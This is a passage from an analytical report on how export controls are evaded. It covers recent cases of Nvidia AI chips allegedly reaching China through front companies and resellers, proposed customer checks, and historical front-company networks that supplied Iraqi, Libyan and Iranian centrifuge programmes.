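The indictment alleges that Earthmade received more than $176 million from two shipping companies in Malaysia between January and October 2024, while the deals were still going on. Shipping companies rarely need several hundred servers of their own, so if the allegation is right, the payments were the clearest sign that the stated end user might not be the real one. But a licensing officer reading an end-user statement doesn't see who pays the invoice.

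*5G CATS* (Rajaraman, Ladd and colleagues, 2026), an engineering paper on locating chips, lists this case among several that investigators reconstructed from shipping and payment records months or years afterward.

The Earthmade case also differs from Karni's in who allegedly lied. In Karni's case, the manufacturer, PerkinElmer, was honest and could co-operate with the agents. Earthmade was itself the exporter, so if prosecutors are right, the company responsible for questioning the end user invented it. The server manufacturer, which the Justice Department has not named, may have seen only a sale to a customer in California. A sale inside the United States is not an export and normally needs no end-user certificate.

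### Checking the customer

The obvious remedy is to check the buyer's statement against information that did not come from the buyer. Banks call this "know your customer", and BIS uses the same name for its guidance to exporters.

Avellar and Grunewald find that most exporters' know-your-customer checks consist of collecting documents. The exporter asks for the customer's name, address, date of incorporation, affiliations and accounts, and sometimes compares them with a local business registry. Since most of this information comes from the customer, it has the same weakness as the certificate. The paper proposes deeper checks for high-risk sales.

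One of these is an ownership search. The exporter, or an auditor it hires, identifies the customer's parent companies, directors, large shareholders and beneficial owners (the people who ultimately own or control it). It then compares their names with the government's lists of restricted parties. Commercial software can automate much of this by searching corporate filings.

An ownership search can expose a buyer that isn't on any list but belongs to somebody who is. However, the search depends on filings, so it may miss a carefully built chain of companies if the database's records are old or missing. It also works only before the sale. Avellar and Grunewald rate its effectiveness as medium, meaning that it gives useful assurance but a sophisticated buyer can get round it.

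Another check compares the declared use with the customer's line of business. The paper suggests having an auditor with local knowledge do this from registry filings and annual reports, since customers can falsify the documents they supply. A biology laboratory seeking unusually large amounts of computing power would raise questions, as would a furniture dealer ordering servers. But someone planning a large diversion can set up or buy a company whose business explains the order, such as a cloud provider. The paper gives this check a low rating because even a moderately resourced buyer acting alone could defeat it.

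Neither check helps much if the exporter doesn't want to know the answer. To address this, Avellar and Grunewald propose independent audits of the exporters' own checks. An auditor would check whether the company had identified the owners, followed up red flags and avoided self-blinding. The exporter would have to file a report on each customer that bought more than a set number of restricted chips in a year.

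An exporter could try to escape scrutiny by not reporting a large customer. The paper proposes that BIS automatically compare the reports with export licences and shipping records, so that a big shipment with no matching report stands out. BIS has no system for accrediting such auditors yet. The paper rates the audits as medium too. All these ratings are the judgement of its two authors, who did not test the checks on real cases.

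The paper also suggests tracing a random sample of chips through the documents, from the manufacturer to the data centre. The auditor would compare the end-user statement with the invoice, the air waybill, the carrier's tracking data and the warehouse's receiving log. This could catch a shipment that went to the wrong city. But a smuggler who forges one document can forge several, as prosecutors say happened with false records in the Super Micro case. The paper gives the method a low rating.

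Karni's order, one of the older cases, would have passed an ownership search and a comparison with the customer's line of business, because Baragwanath is a real hospital with a real use for spark gaps. A telephone call to the hospital's purchasing department would probably have stopped it. The same two checks would have confirmed that the genuine Chinese firms in the MKS applications existed and used pressure gauges, but not revealed that they hadn't ordered these ones. An exporter therefore needs to confirm the order with the named user, through contact details it has found for itself. An ownership search might have exposed the MKS shell companies, if the filings had led back to an employee.

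An audit seems most relevant to Earthmade, because the exporter itself allegedly committed the fraud. An auditor who compared the named end users with the bank statements would have had reason to question $176 million.

### Reported lapses at Nvidia and Commerce

On 2 October 2026, the day after the Earthmade arrest, Dent (2026) reported in *NVIDIA's smuggling problem is getting worse* that US officials had pointed to gaps in Nvidia's due diligence on smuggling.

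Nvidia had faced similar questions over Megaspeed, a large customer in Singapore. The New York Times article *A Mystery C.E.O. and Billions in Sales* traced Megaspeed's business listings to a near-empty office in Singapore and a dilapidated storefront outside Kuala Lumpur. Nvidia replied that there was no evidence that its chips had been smuggled into China and that it had discussed Megaspeed with the US government. Its compliance team had also looked into Megaspeed. A lack of evidence is a reasonable legal defence for a seller, whose liability depends on what it knew, but it doesn't show how hard the seller looked.

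Ownership can matter even when the buyer is in the United States. Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia AI Chips Reach Chinese-Linked Firms, Raising US Security Concerns* (2026) summarises a CBS News investigation which found that some Chinese-owned American companies had leased or sold advanced Nvidia chips to firms in Southeast Asia. An exporter that checked only the customer's address would not have learned that the company was Chinese-owned.

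Nvidia has begun to ask some customers for more than paperwork. Mills (2026), in *Nvidia China Chip Controls Undermined by Smuggling*, cites a Bloomberg report that buyers who want Nvidia's cloud-partner status, particularly in Southeast Asia, must now enrol in software that tracks where their chips are. Enrolling does not automatically share the location with Nvidia or US authorities.

The best-documented lapse concerns the government's own review. In January 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) opened H200 sales to case-by-case licensing. Its *Department of Commerce Revises License Review Policy for Semiconductors Exported to China* (2026) described a policy of shipping to "approved customers". New Matrix was one company that passed the review, and the department cleared it to build H200 chips into servers.

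Reporters went to New Matrix's registered address, in an industrial park on the edge of Beijing, and found an unfinished room with wires hanging from the ceiling. The company was 17 months old and was not listed in the building's directory (Swanson, Huang and Bradsher 2026, *ABD, Nvidia çipleri için onay verdi*, the Turkish edition of their New York Times report). The park's management had no record of it either, according to Times of AI's *NYT* (2026), an English summary. Chinese corporate records linked two of New Matrix's main owners to companies connected to Wise Road, a private equity firm that Commerce had put on the Entity List in 2024. Two analysts told the newspaper they believed New Matrix might be a front for firms associated with Wise Road. New Matrix did not respond to the reporters.

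It was the second such case. In September the newspaper had found an apparently unused office at the address of Maginfra, another approved company. Analysts link Maginfra to Inspur, a blacklisted server maker. About two dozen Chinese firms had approval to buy or handle H200s, including well-known ones such as Baidu and BYD.

Liza Tobin, a former China director at the National Security Council, told the newspaper she doubted that either Commerce or Nvidia was doing the due diligence needed to make buyers keep to the licence terms, according to Tom's Hardware's *Two Chinese companies cleared to buy banned Nvidia AI chips*. BIS replied that it carefully reviews every application for national security risks, and that it had imposed $324 million in penalties in 2025 and hired more than 90 enforcement officers in 2026. Nvidia's spokesman, John Rizzo, replied that China's armed forces would be foolish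 to rely on American technology, and that Beijing was holding down imports of the H200 to favour Chinese chips.

Nvidia is right about the limits. In July, Jeffrey Kessler, a senior Commerce official, told Congress that only a very small quantity of H200s had reached China and Hong Kong (Quaggin, 2026, *US says Nvidia's H200 exports to China remain 'trivial' despite approvals*). An approval for New Matrix therefore doesn't show that it received any chips. An empty office doesn't prove fraud either, since a young company may be registered in one place and work in another. But Rizzo's answer concerns how many chips China lets in and whether its army would want them. It doesn't establish who New Matrix is, which the licence review was supposed to do.

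Unlike the lies in the MKS applications, these warning signs were public. The reporters found them in corporate filings and by visiting the address, and the kind of ownership search Avellar and Grunewald describe would probably have turned up the connection to Wise Road. Commerce may have seen it and approved the company anyway. The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* cites three people with knowledge of the matter who say that Kessler, who runs BIS, pressed his staff to speed up H200 approvals. If they are right, a better certificate would have made little difference. Only about two dozen companies were approved, so BIS could have had someone visit every address.

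## How did front companies supply nuclear programmes?

In the nuclear trade, false end-user certificates have often come from front companies, which pose as the buyer to hide the real one. Iraq, Libya and Iran all used such firms, mainly to obtain gas centrifuges. A centrifuge spins uranium gas in a thin-walled tube, called a rotor, to concentrate the isotope that bombs need. One machine enriches very little, so a plant links hundreds or thousands of them, and its builders need thousands of copies of each part.

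### The usual route

UNMOVIC, the UN commission in charge of Iraq's chemical, biological and missile disarmament, used contracts, bank accounts and interviews to work out how Iraq bought its equipment. *Iraq's procurement for its weapons of mass destruction programmes* (UNMOVIC, 2005) and the nuclear cases together suggest a procurement route of about five steps.

1. The weapons programme passes its order to an organisation with an ordinary reason to buy. Iraq's chemical weapons programme, for example, bought through the state oil refining organisation.
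2. A broker in a country with light controls signs the end-user certificate. For centrifuge parts, the broker was often in Dubai.
3. Trading companies working for the broker divide the order among several manufacturers, so that none of them sees the whole.
4. The trading companies give each manufacturer a plausible civilian use.
5. Freight forwarders send the goods through one or more ports, sometimes under new papers or labels, and a local carrier takes them the rest of the way.

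Iraq split its order for the iron magnet cores it needed to enrich uranium with electromagnets. The IAEA (1991) reported after an inspection that a large west European foundry made six pieces for Iraq's State Electric Establishment and shipped them directly. At about the same time, a European company ordered 28 pieces from the foundry, six of them identical to the first six. The foundry sent these to a German seaport, where someone redirected them to Iraq. The European company would have ordered more if the foundry could have worked faster, so the inspectors suspected that other foundries had orders too. The foundry may have known that Iraq was the customer for some of the iron, but the purpose of the rough blocks was not apparent.

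In 2002, Libya imported about 16 kg of uranium compounds for use as laboratory standards. Most of the bottles had false labels naming non-nuclear chemicals, and none showed the manufacturer's address.

### Iraq buys its suppliers

Iraq also bought manufacturers. In October 1987 the British company TMG Engineering took over a struggling toolmaker in Coventry, soon renamed Matrix Churchill. Iraq controlled TMG through a holding company, though TMG presented itself as a group of European and Middle Eastern investors. Safa al-Habobi, who ran Iraq's secret military purchasing in Europe, chaired all three firms. This account comes from *Matrix Churchill Group*, a case study on exportcontrols.info by the Institute for Science and International Security, a Washington research group.

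Matrix Churchill made computer-controlled machine tools, which can cut parts for cars or for shells. British controls on them were weak in the 1980s, but a machine customised for weapons parts needed a licence that authorised that use. The company therefore described military orders as civilian. In October 1988 it applied to export £10 million worth of tools, software and fixtures, which it said were for "mechanical engineering" and the production of metal components. They were actually for making long-range artillery rockets. The buyer was the Nassr establishment, which also bought American goods for Iraq's missile programme, according to the Wisconsin Project. Britain granted the licence, but it expired before the goods shipped. Officials renewed it in July 1990, but Iraq's invasion of Kuwait a few days later ended the deal.

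Matrix Churchill also made centrifuge parts in its own workshops, from Iraqi drawings. In 1989 and early 1990 it worked on an order for more than 30 kinds of component, with 10 to 30 of each and over 600 pieces in all.

The British government knew a good deal about the company's military business because two senior officials at the company, Mark Gutteridge and Paul Henderson, were informing British intelligence. The government let most of the sales go ahead, partly to protect these sources and partly because it feared losing Iraqi business to other European countries. Junior ministers had also begun interpreting the export guidelines more liberally in 1988, without telling Parliament or Customs, according to MEED's *How the UK backed Saddam*.

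In the spring of 1990 West German authorities warned British Customs that Matrix Churchill's tools were going to Iraq for military use. Customs investigated and prosecuted the executives for deceiving licensing officials. *The Scott Report*, published by Oxford University Press, recounts that the trial collapsed in November 1992, when a former minister, Alan Clark, admitted he had known the tools could make shells. Sir Richard Scott, the judge who led the official inquiry, concluded that another minister, William Waldegrave, would not have allowed the licences had he known the true state of the intelligence. So the false statements on the applications deceived only part of the government.

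In West Germany, an Iraqi front called Al Arabi Trading Company owned half of H+H Metalform, a maker of flow-forming machines, which press metal into thin and very precise tubes. In December 1988 H+H sold Iraq a machine and related equipment for 6.3 million marks, and the shipment arrived by truck through Turkey a year later. The firm's introductions helped Iraq more than its machines did, according to exportcontrols.info's *Iraq's Acquisition of Gas Centrifuge Technology*. H+H put Iraq in touch with Walter Busse, a retired centrifuge specialist, who recommended his former colleague Bruno Stemmler. In August 1988 Stemmler flew to Baghdad with 20 to 30 centimetres of centrifuge documents in a bag, some of them classified. Customs officers looking for listed equipment would have had little reason to open it. The documents allowed Iraq to switch to a much better centrifuge design.

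Dietrich Hinze, a co-owner of H+H, also found suppliers and arranged visits for Iraqi buyers. The Iraqis told one German company that they needed valves and pipes to repair a reactor that Israel had bombed in 1981. They told another that its aluminium tubes were for the oil industry. To get centrifuge bearings, Hinze and an Iraqi official spent about a week in Switzerland buying some 1,000 sets of the tiny pins and balls used in dental drills. Stemmler had suggested dental suppliers because they were unlikely to be suspicious.

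Almost none of this came out through export licensing. Before the 1991 Gulf War, the IAEA had no hard information about Iraq's secret nuclear work. Afterwards its inspectors found equipment, seized documents and received leads from national intelligence agencies. They did not grasp the importance of Rashdiya, the main centrifuge laboratory, until Saddam Hussein's son-in-law Hussein Kamel defected in August 1995. Stemmler had worked there, but Iraqi drivers had taken him by such a roundabout route that he later gave German authorities a location on the wrong side of Baghdad.

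By then Iraq had obtained large amounts of material and equipment. After the defection it handed over 17 tonnes of maraging steel, a very strong alloy used for rotors, and enough carbon fibre for more than 1,000 centrifuges, according to exportcontrols.info. Inspectors had found 150 Matrix Churchill machine tools by the end of 1992, although the centrifuge programme had used few, if any, of them. The IAEA destroyed or disabled more than 1,900 items and 600 tons of sensitive alloys, according to FAS's *IAEA and Iraqi Nuclear Weapons*. The agency found no sign that Iraq had produced more than a few grams of material usable in a weapon.

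### Libya's order for 10,000 centrifuges

Abdul Qadeer Khan, the metallurgist who built Pakistan's enrichment programme, later sold the same technology abroad through a loose network of traders and engineers. Libya was his most ambitious customer. The IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2008) reports that Libya received 20 assembled centrifuges of an older model in 1997, along with parts for 200 more. In September 2000 it received two centrifuges of a more advanced model. It then ordered 5,000 of these and later raised the order to 10,000.

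No single manufacturer could openly fill such an order, so the network arranged for companies and workshops in 13 countries to make or ship the equipment. Eight of the 13, including Germany, Japan and Switzerland, belonged to the Nuclear Suppliers Group, but Malaysia did not.

The main organiser was Buhary Seyed Abu Tahir, a Sri Lankan businessman in Dubai whose family firm had sold air conditioners to Khan's laboratory. In 2001 he offered a contract for oil and gas components to SCOPE, an engineering company in Shah Alam, near Kuala Lumpur. Its factory had about 30 permanent staff. These details come from the Malaysian Police's *Press Release by Inspector General of Police* (2004), which is based partly on what Tahir told his interrogators.

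On Tahir's recommendation, SCOPE hired a Swiss engineer, Urs Tinner, as a consultant. His father, Friedrich, had dealt with Khan since the 1980s and arranged the purchase of some of the factory's machines. Urs Tinner had SCOPE buy 300 tonnes of aluminium from the Singapore subsidiary of a German company, Bikar Metal. The alloys were not controlled. *A Selection of Internal Bikar Metal Asia Invoices, Delivery Notices, and Facsimiles*, published by the Institute for Science and International Security, includes a delivery note that lists a tube 2.3 metres long. SCOPE made each tube of this kind into two centrifuge casings.

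Tinner collected his drawings whenever a component was finished and erased the copies on the factory's computer. He told staff he was protecting trade secrets. Between December 2002 and August 2003, SCOPE sent four shipments to Aryash Trading Company in Dubai. The whole order was worth about 13 million ringgit, roughly $3.4 million at the time.

Tahir had the parts loaded in Dubai for Libya. On 4 October 2003 officials searched the German-owned ship BBC China at Taranto in Italy and removed five containers. They held 2,208 casings, 2,208 molecular pumps and thousands of smaller parts, packed in wooden boxes with SCOPE's logo. At one casing per machine, the casings would cover about a fifth of Libya's order. The Malaysian police did not know what SCOPE was making when officers from the CIA and Britain's MI6 told them about the seizure five weeks later.

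Some goods still reached Libya. Another container of centrifuge parts escaped the search and arrived in March 2004, according to the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2004). Tahir claimed he had also sent electrical cabinets and voltage regulators through Dubai two weeks after the seizure, and that they arrived without difficulty.

Libya renounced its weapons programme on 19 December 2003. Large quantities of parts for the advanced centrifuge model had been arriving for a year, but they included no rotors or other rotating parts. Inspectors found the delivered parts in unopened boxes. Libya had also received weapon design documents and uranium hexafluoride, the gas that centrifuges enrich. It had discussed buying 20 tonnes of the gas and received about 2. A set of supporting equipment for all 10,000 centrifuges was still in another African country.

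Export controls gave authorities few grounds to stop these shipments. Malaysian law did not cover the parts, and the United Arab Emirates, which includes Dubai, had no general law on strategic exports until 2007. European controls applied to some of the machines and materials, but exporters had been told the goods were going to an ordinary destination. A catch-all clause would have covered the aluminium only if its exporter or the authorities had known what SCOPE was making.

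The police claimed that SCOPE's staff did not recognise centrifuge parts. This is believable, because experts at Malaysia's nuclear licensing board could not positively identify the parts from photographs. But the police also had reason to play down SCOPE's role, because the company had links to the prime minister's son, as Malaysiakini's *Japan's nuclear trail leads to Malaysia* pointed out. They put most of the blame on Europeans.

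Making parts in a third country considerably weakens a supplier state's controls. European export officials could check finished centrifuge casings against their lists, but no listed item left Europe when the casings were made in Malaysia from unlisted aluminium supplied from Singapore. The network still had to move machines and expertise, but it could send drawings electronically. The IAEA found much of the network's sensitive information, including weapon designs, in electronic form.

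### Iran from 1987 to the return of UN sanctions

Iran bought from Khan's network before Libya did. The IAEA traces Iran's acquisition of centrifuge technology to a 1987 offer. According to Tahir, Khan asked him in 1994 or 1995 to send two containers of used centrifuges from Pakistan to Iran. Tahir moved them through Dubai on an Iranian company's ship. The Iranians paid about $3 million in cash, which arrived in two briefcases and went to the apartment Khan used as a guesthouse.

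Iran also benefited from UN sanctions on Libya. Libya had agreed to buy centrifuge equipment from Khan in 1991, but the sanctions, imposed in 1992, helped to halt the deal, and much of the equipment stayed in storage in Dubai. Iranian scientists later told the IAEA that they had seen some of it and received some.

The Nuclear Suppliers Group's rules did not bind Pakistan, which was not a member, or the traders in Dubai. Governments had more success stopping open purchases. An assessment published by Iran Watch describes 1997 as a poor year for Iran's nuclear buyers because of outside efforts to stop the flow of technology. China, for example, had ended its cooperation on a uranium conversion plant, which Iran later built itself at Isfahan using Chinese designs.

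In August 2002 an Iranian opposition group revealed an undeclared nuclear site at Natanz. IAEA inspectors visited in February 2003 and found a pilot plant with more than 100 centrifuges in place and parts for many more. By then Iran had the design and was making components itself, so an embargo could no longer deny it the basic technology.

From December 2006, the UN Security Council required every state to prevent Iran from getting listed nuclear goods and other items that could help it enrich uranium. Iran's buyers kept seeking materials and components that its factories could not make well enough. Their purchases included MKS pressure gauges, for which staff in Shanghai had obtained licences with false papers. Investigators found these purchases through intelligence, customs checks and company records, often only after deliveries had begun.

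Other Iranian buyers used the same kind of route. Mayrow General Trading, a company in Dubai, belonged to a network accused of obtaining American electronics that could be used in roadside bombs. In each alleged case, the goods went through other countries first, according to the Institute for Science and International Security.

Under the 2015 nuclear deal, the Security Council lifted most of its nuclear sanctions in January 2016 and disbanded the UN Panel of Experts. Iran could then buy listed nuclear goods with the Council's approval. Outside researchers have since had to rely more on indirect signs. In *Further Indications of Iran's Renewed Interest in Maraging Steel*, Burkhard and Albright used IAEA reports and a 2021 video from Iran's atomic energy organisation. They found that Iran had a renewed interest in metal bellows, which are flexible joints in a centrifuge's rotor, and argued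 that the metal was most likely maraging steel. Their evidence concerns what Iran wanted to build, not where it would get the steel or whether it had bought any.

By June 2025, when Israel and the United States bombed its enrichment sites, Iran had about 440 kg of uranium enriched to 60%, close to weapons grade. Britain, France and Germany began the process of restoring UN sanctions in August, and the sanctions returned on 28 September. Every state must again withhold the listed goods, but Russia and China rejected the return of the sanctions as legally invalid. Both belong to the Nuclear Suppliers Group, so its guidelines still apply to their exports. But a UN ban is much less useful if two major industrial countries do not recognise it, and Iranian buyers entered 2026 with an obvious reason to try those countries first.

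### Suppliers who kept quiet

When the Iraqis wanted a product, Hinze telephoned all the companies that could supply it and asked whether they would receive an Iraqi delegation. Many refused, but he always found at least one that agreed. If several of the companies had reported those calls, German officials could have seen what Iraq was trying to buy before it found a seller.

An even better opportunity came on 6 September 1988, when Stemmler asked a long-standing colleague at MAN, his German employer, for centrifuge documents or rejected parts, and said that Iraq or Iran was interested. The colleague refused and tried to talk him out of it. The colleague later said he then suggested that they forget the meeting had taken place. Stemmler continued to help Iraq.

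Informants inside the trade have been more useful. Urs Tinner said publicly in 2009 that he had told the CIA about the shipment to Libya. If he did, the most important interception in the Libyan case depended on someone who had helped arrange the manufacturing. Information from suppliers can also help long after a sale. In the 1990s a company told UN inspectors how much bacterial growth medium it had sold Iraq, and the inspectors used the figures to press Iraq into admitting parts of its biological weapons programme in 1995.

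But a tip is only useful if the government acts on it, and Britain let Matrix Churchill's exports continue despite its informants' reports.

### Light punishments

Few of those involved spent long in prison. A German court convicted senior officials of H+H in 1994 of breaking export laws on conventional arms and missiles. Prosecutors learned the details of the firm's centrifuge work over the next two years but brought no further charges. US prosecutors decided they could not prove that Matrix Churchill's Ohio subsidiary had broken export law.

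The Libyan case ended similarly. Malaysia found that SCOPE had broken no law, and held Tahir without trial from 2004 to 2008. Pakistan's president pardoned Khan, who spent about five years under house arrest. Friedrich Tinner and his sons Urs and Marco pleaded guilty in Switzerland in 2012, but none of them had to return to prison. A full trial was difficult because the Swiss government had destroyed much of the evidence, including weapon designs, in 2007.

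Weak export laws explain only some of these results. Government secrecy also hindered the British and Swiss cases, and proof of what a supplier knew was often in another country. A trader in Dubai or a consultant near Munich must have thought the risk small compared with the fee. Stemmler received at least 150,000 marks from Iraq and was asking for a house on the Tigris.

### Did the controls mostly fail?

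The case that export controls failed is strong. Iraq obtained enough machines, materials and advice to start building a centrifuge industry. Libya's parts came partly from countries with modern export controls. Iran built a large enrichment programme despite UN sanctions. In all three cases, authorities learned most of what they know from inspections, informants or defectors, and little from licensing officers.

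Controls raised prices. According to exportcontrols.info, Khan said that the foreign front companies working for Pakistan added commissions of 15 to 25% to the original price. That markup is large for an ordinary business but not for a government that wants a bomb. UNMOVIC likewise found that long chains of brokers and bank accounts significantly increased what Iraq paid.

Some shortages were more serious. Iraq acknowledged that the new controls of the 1980s left its chemical weapons programme short of ingredients and slowed its missile projects. It also failed to buy fermenters for a dedicated biological weapons plant. Iraq responded by stockpiling and by buying from countries with looser rules, and it still obtained over 1,000 tons of chemical ingredients through brokers. These examples don't cover the nuclear programme, but they are good evidence that the same methods could get round controls,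 though with shortages and delays.

Secrecy also caused mistakes. In 1989 Iraq hired the German firm Interatom to construct a building for assembling and testing centrifuges, but told the firm it was a tube workshop. Iraqi engineers had to specify the rooms without explaining their purpose, and they kept the centrifuge staff away from the contractor. When they decided to test 120 centrifuges instead of 36, they had to rearrange the building. Construction fell far behind. Libya bought a uranium conversion plant that came without assembly or operating instructions, and paid for pipes that never arrived. A buyer in an open market could have asked the manufacturer for help or sued for the money.

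Some of Iraq's difficulties were technical. H+H agreed to make about 50 maraging steel rotors for Iraq but could not meet the specifications. MAN had also struggled with such rotors, and its engineers treasured the first good one and kept it. Iraq might have had trouble even if it could have bought openly, but it could then have gone to one of the few companies that already knew how to make the rotors instead of relying on a firm that was still learning.

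The controls seem to have hurt most when very few companies could make a part. Libya received thousands of casings, which a small workshop could cut from ordinary aluminium, but no rotors for its advanced centrifuges. Timing may partly explain this, since Libya gave up its programme while deliveries were still under way. Iran kept going for much longer and learned to make its own rotors.

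## How do restricted AI chips reach China through third countries?

Front companies also appear in most of the known chip-smuggling cases, but their job is easier than that of A.Q. Khan's suppliers. Libya's centrifuges required thousands of parts from workshops in several countries, whereas a chip smuggler needs only a finished, ready-to-run server of a kind that several manufacturers sell in volume.

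### Where chips leave the sales chain

A data centre can buy Nvidia chips directly from Nvidia, from a server builder such as Dell, Lenovo or Super Micro, or through middlemen. Avellar and Grunewald describe two layers of middlemen. A few large distributors, notably TD Synnex, Ingram Micro and Arrow Electronics, supply resellers and rarely sell to the final user. The resellers are mostly small firms and operate all over the world. To follow every sale, an auditor would need company records from many countries.

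Much of the smuggling seems to go through these small firms. In Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*, Erich Grunewald describes the usual pattern. A shell company or distributor in Malaysia or a similar country imports the chips legally, relabels them, sends them to China and then disappears. Shipments range from a handful of chips to 10,000. Some Chinese sellers have told reporters that they label the boxes as tea or toys, according to *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025), from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank.

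Diversion can also begin inside the United States, where a front company buys chips from an American supplier and exports them under a false description. Prosecutors accuse Earthmade of doing something similar.

The largest suspected leaks involve companies that run data centres or appear to. Such a company has a good reason to order thousands of chips, so a seller would struggle to notice that some never get installed.

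### The American prosecutions

The strongest evidence comes from a Houston case, because the main defendant, Alan Hao Hsu, and his company, Hao Global, pleaded guilty in October 2025 to smuggling and unlawful exports. Between October 2024 and May 2025, they and others exported, or tried to export, at least $160 million worth of H100s and H200s, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *U.S. authorities shut down major China-linked AI tech smuggling network*. They received more than $50 million in wire transfers from China. *Prosecutors Map Nvidia's Smuggling Route to China* (Dennis, 2026) reports that Hsu bought the chips from a supplier in North Carolina and shipped them as "adapter modules" and "computer servers".

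According to court documents obtained by CyberScoop, the exports and attempted exports totaled more than 7,000 chips, but far fewer may have reached China. *Diversion and resale* (2026), an estimate of the whole trade by the research group Epoch AI, uses the plea deal's figure of 1,776 chips believed to have arrived. The authorities seized more than $50 million worth of chips in the wider investigation, Operation Gatekeeper.

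The relabelling of chips, the best-known detail of the Houston case, is still an allegation. Prosecutors say that Fanyue Gong, who owns a technology company in New York, worked with people who bought Nvidia chips through straw purchasers. These buyers allegedly told suppliers that the goods were for customers in America or in countries that needed no licence. Gong's workers then allegedly replaced the Nvidia labels, in several American warehouses, with ones reading "SANDKYAN", the name of a nonexistent company. The export papers described the chips as generic computer parts.

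Benlin Yuan, who runs the Virginia subsidiary of a Beijing IT company, allegedly helped a Hong Kong logistics firm recruit people to inspect the relabelled goods. Prosecutors say he agreed that the inspectors would avoid mentioning China. The Wire China reports that Gong and Yuan have pleaded not guilty, and that the Justice Department announced the case on the day the government said it would allow H200 sales to China.

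The Tampa case, from November 2025, is much smaller. Prosecutors say Hon Ning Ho and Cham Li ran a company called Janford Realtor, which collected $3.89 million in wire transfers from China. The group allegedly sent 400 of Nvidia's older A100 chips to China through Malaysia and Thailand. Agents stopped a second shipment of 50 H200s. Prosecutors told the court that Janford had never completed a property deal. Even a quick check of its business should have raised questions about why an estate agent was buying A100s.

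In August 2025, federal agents arrested Chuan Geng and Shiwei Yang near Los Angeles. Their company, ALX Solutions, had opened shortly after the October 2022 controls began. ALX made at least 21 shipments to freight forwarders and shipping companies in Singapore and Malaysia, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Two Chinese Nationals Arrested on Federal Complaint*. None of those companies paid for the goods, and the money came from firms in Hong Kong and China, including $1 million from one Chinese company in January 2024. Investigators say they found messages on the defendants' phones about sending chips to China through Malaysia.

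The complaint values the exports at tens of millions of dollars, and Epoch AI estimates that they totaled about 1,600 chips. The judge took no pleas at the first hearing, so these too are allegations. The payments are the clearest clue, as they were with Earthmade.

EconoTimes' *Five U.S. Cases Trace Alleged Routes for Nvidia Equipment to China* counts 14 defendants in five American prosecutions, including the far larger one over Super Micro's servers. Some have ended in guilty pleas and judgments. In one case, which the article does not identify, a ruling excluded key evidence. Such a ruling can make a prosecution fail even if the chips did go to China, which is a reason not to add up the dollar figures in the charges as if courts had accepted them all.

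The profits help explain why people take the risk. CNAS estimated that smugglers made about $140 million from three deals reported in the press, while BIS had about $55 million a year for export enforcement.

### Megaspeed

Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud company spun off from a Chinese gaming business, is the most important suspected case, although nobody has charged it with smuggling. A Bloomberg investigation quoted by Epoch AI found that Megaspeed imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, worth at least $4.6 billion, between 2023 and November 2025. When Nvidia catalogued the company's servers, it found the equivalent of about 86,000 chips.

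That leaves about 50,000 chips unaccounted for. They could be in China, or they could have been in storage or awaiting installation. Epoch AI uses zero as its lower bound for the number diverted.

Megaspeed's internal records, which Reuters reviewed, suggest another line of business. AsiaOne's *Megaspeed records reveal $16.7b in Nvidia deals with Alibaba unit, Inspur-linked supplier* (2026) describes 110 contract approvals from 2024 and 2025, worth US$13.3 billion in total (the headline figure is in Singapore dollars). The total is a poor guide to how many chips Megaspeed bought, because it includes deposits and loans. The Straits Times' *Megaspeed's US$13b in AI computing deals* (2026) notes that about $300 million of it was for cloud services between Megaspeed's subsidiaries in Singapore and Malaysia.

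Some of the largest entries involve Apex Enterprise Solutions, a Singapore subsidiary of the Chinese technology company Alibaba. One is a refundable deposit of $2.12 billion for 615 computing systems, and another is a $1.52 billion order for 440 systems with Nvidia's Blackwell chips. Each works out at about $3.4 million a system, which suggests whole racks rather than eight-chip servers. Both entries amended an agreement to supply computing power. Until recently, US rules left Chinese firms free to do much of this kind of renting, as the next section explains.

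Reuters found no evidence in the records that hardware had reached China, and the records did not show who used the computing power. Megaspeed may have served Chinese customers mainly by renting them chips abroad. Renting would not be smuggling, but it would still have given those customers the computing power that the controls were meant to deny them.

Washington's inquiry into Megaspeed began in 2024, but BIS did not add the company to the Entity List until 23 November 2026, along with Apex and five other companies in the region, according to *US blacklists Megaspeed, targeting firm central to Nvidia crisis* (2026). In May 2025 the Commerce Department asked Nvidia for records of its sales to Megaspeed, and in June Nvidia put the company on an internal list of customers it would not sell to. Around the same time, BIS agents carried out an end-use check and interviewed Alice Huang, then a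 senior Megaspeed executive. In the 17 months before the listing, Nvidia's refusal to sell was a company decision that did not by itself bind other sellers.

Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent publicly blamed the Commerce Department for the delay. President Trump defended his Commerce Secretary, saying he had been careful not to upset China. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, questioned the listing itself because it lacks a footnote that usually extends such listings to goods made abroad, where Nvidia's chips are fabricated. BIS replied that its existing rules cover AI chips wherever they are made.

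Megaspeed has denied wrongdoing and says it complies with all applicable laws, including US export controls. It also says Alice Huang left in August 2025. Alibaba disputes the listing of Apex and says it has never diverted chips in breach of US restrictions.

### Nvidia's changing answer

Singapore charged three men over suspected server diversion in February 2025. Several news organisations had also interviewed people selling restricted chips in China by that May, when Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told reporters in Taiwan, "There's no evidence of any AI chip diversion." The Commerce Department requested the Megaspeed records the same month.

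He may have meant that Nvidia itself had no proof, which is possible, since the company often can't see what happens after a distributor resells its chips. But Hsu's guilty plea that October showed that at least some Nvidia chips had reached China illegally.

Huang resigned from Nvidia on 12 November 2026 after reports about his relationship with Alice Huang, and the board reinstated him 11 days later. Reuters could not verify the reports or her alleged links to the Chinese government, which China denies. A spokesperson then said that Nvidia was co-operating with congressional investigations and strictly followed the government's lists of prohibited buyers. Following the lists would not have stopped sales to Megaspeed, which was on none of them until late November. Nvidia went further than the policy its spokesperson described by refusing to sell to Megaspeed from June 2025, but by then billions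 of dollars' worth of hardware had been delivered.

The records also show that Megaspeed bought from Aivres Systems, a Californian server maker with ownership ties to Inspur, the blacklisted Chinese manufacturer. Nvidia said it was completing its checks on Aivres and did not plan to sell to the company. On 30 November Nvidia announced a new compliance officer, who will report to Huang and the board.

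### Purchases by blacklisted universities

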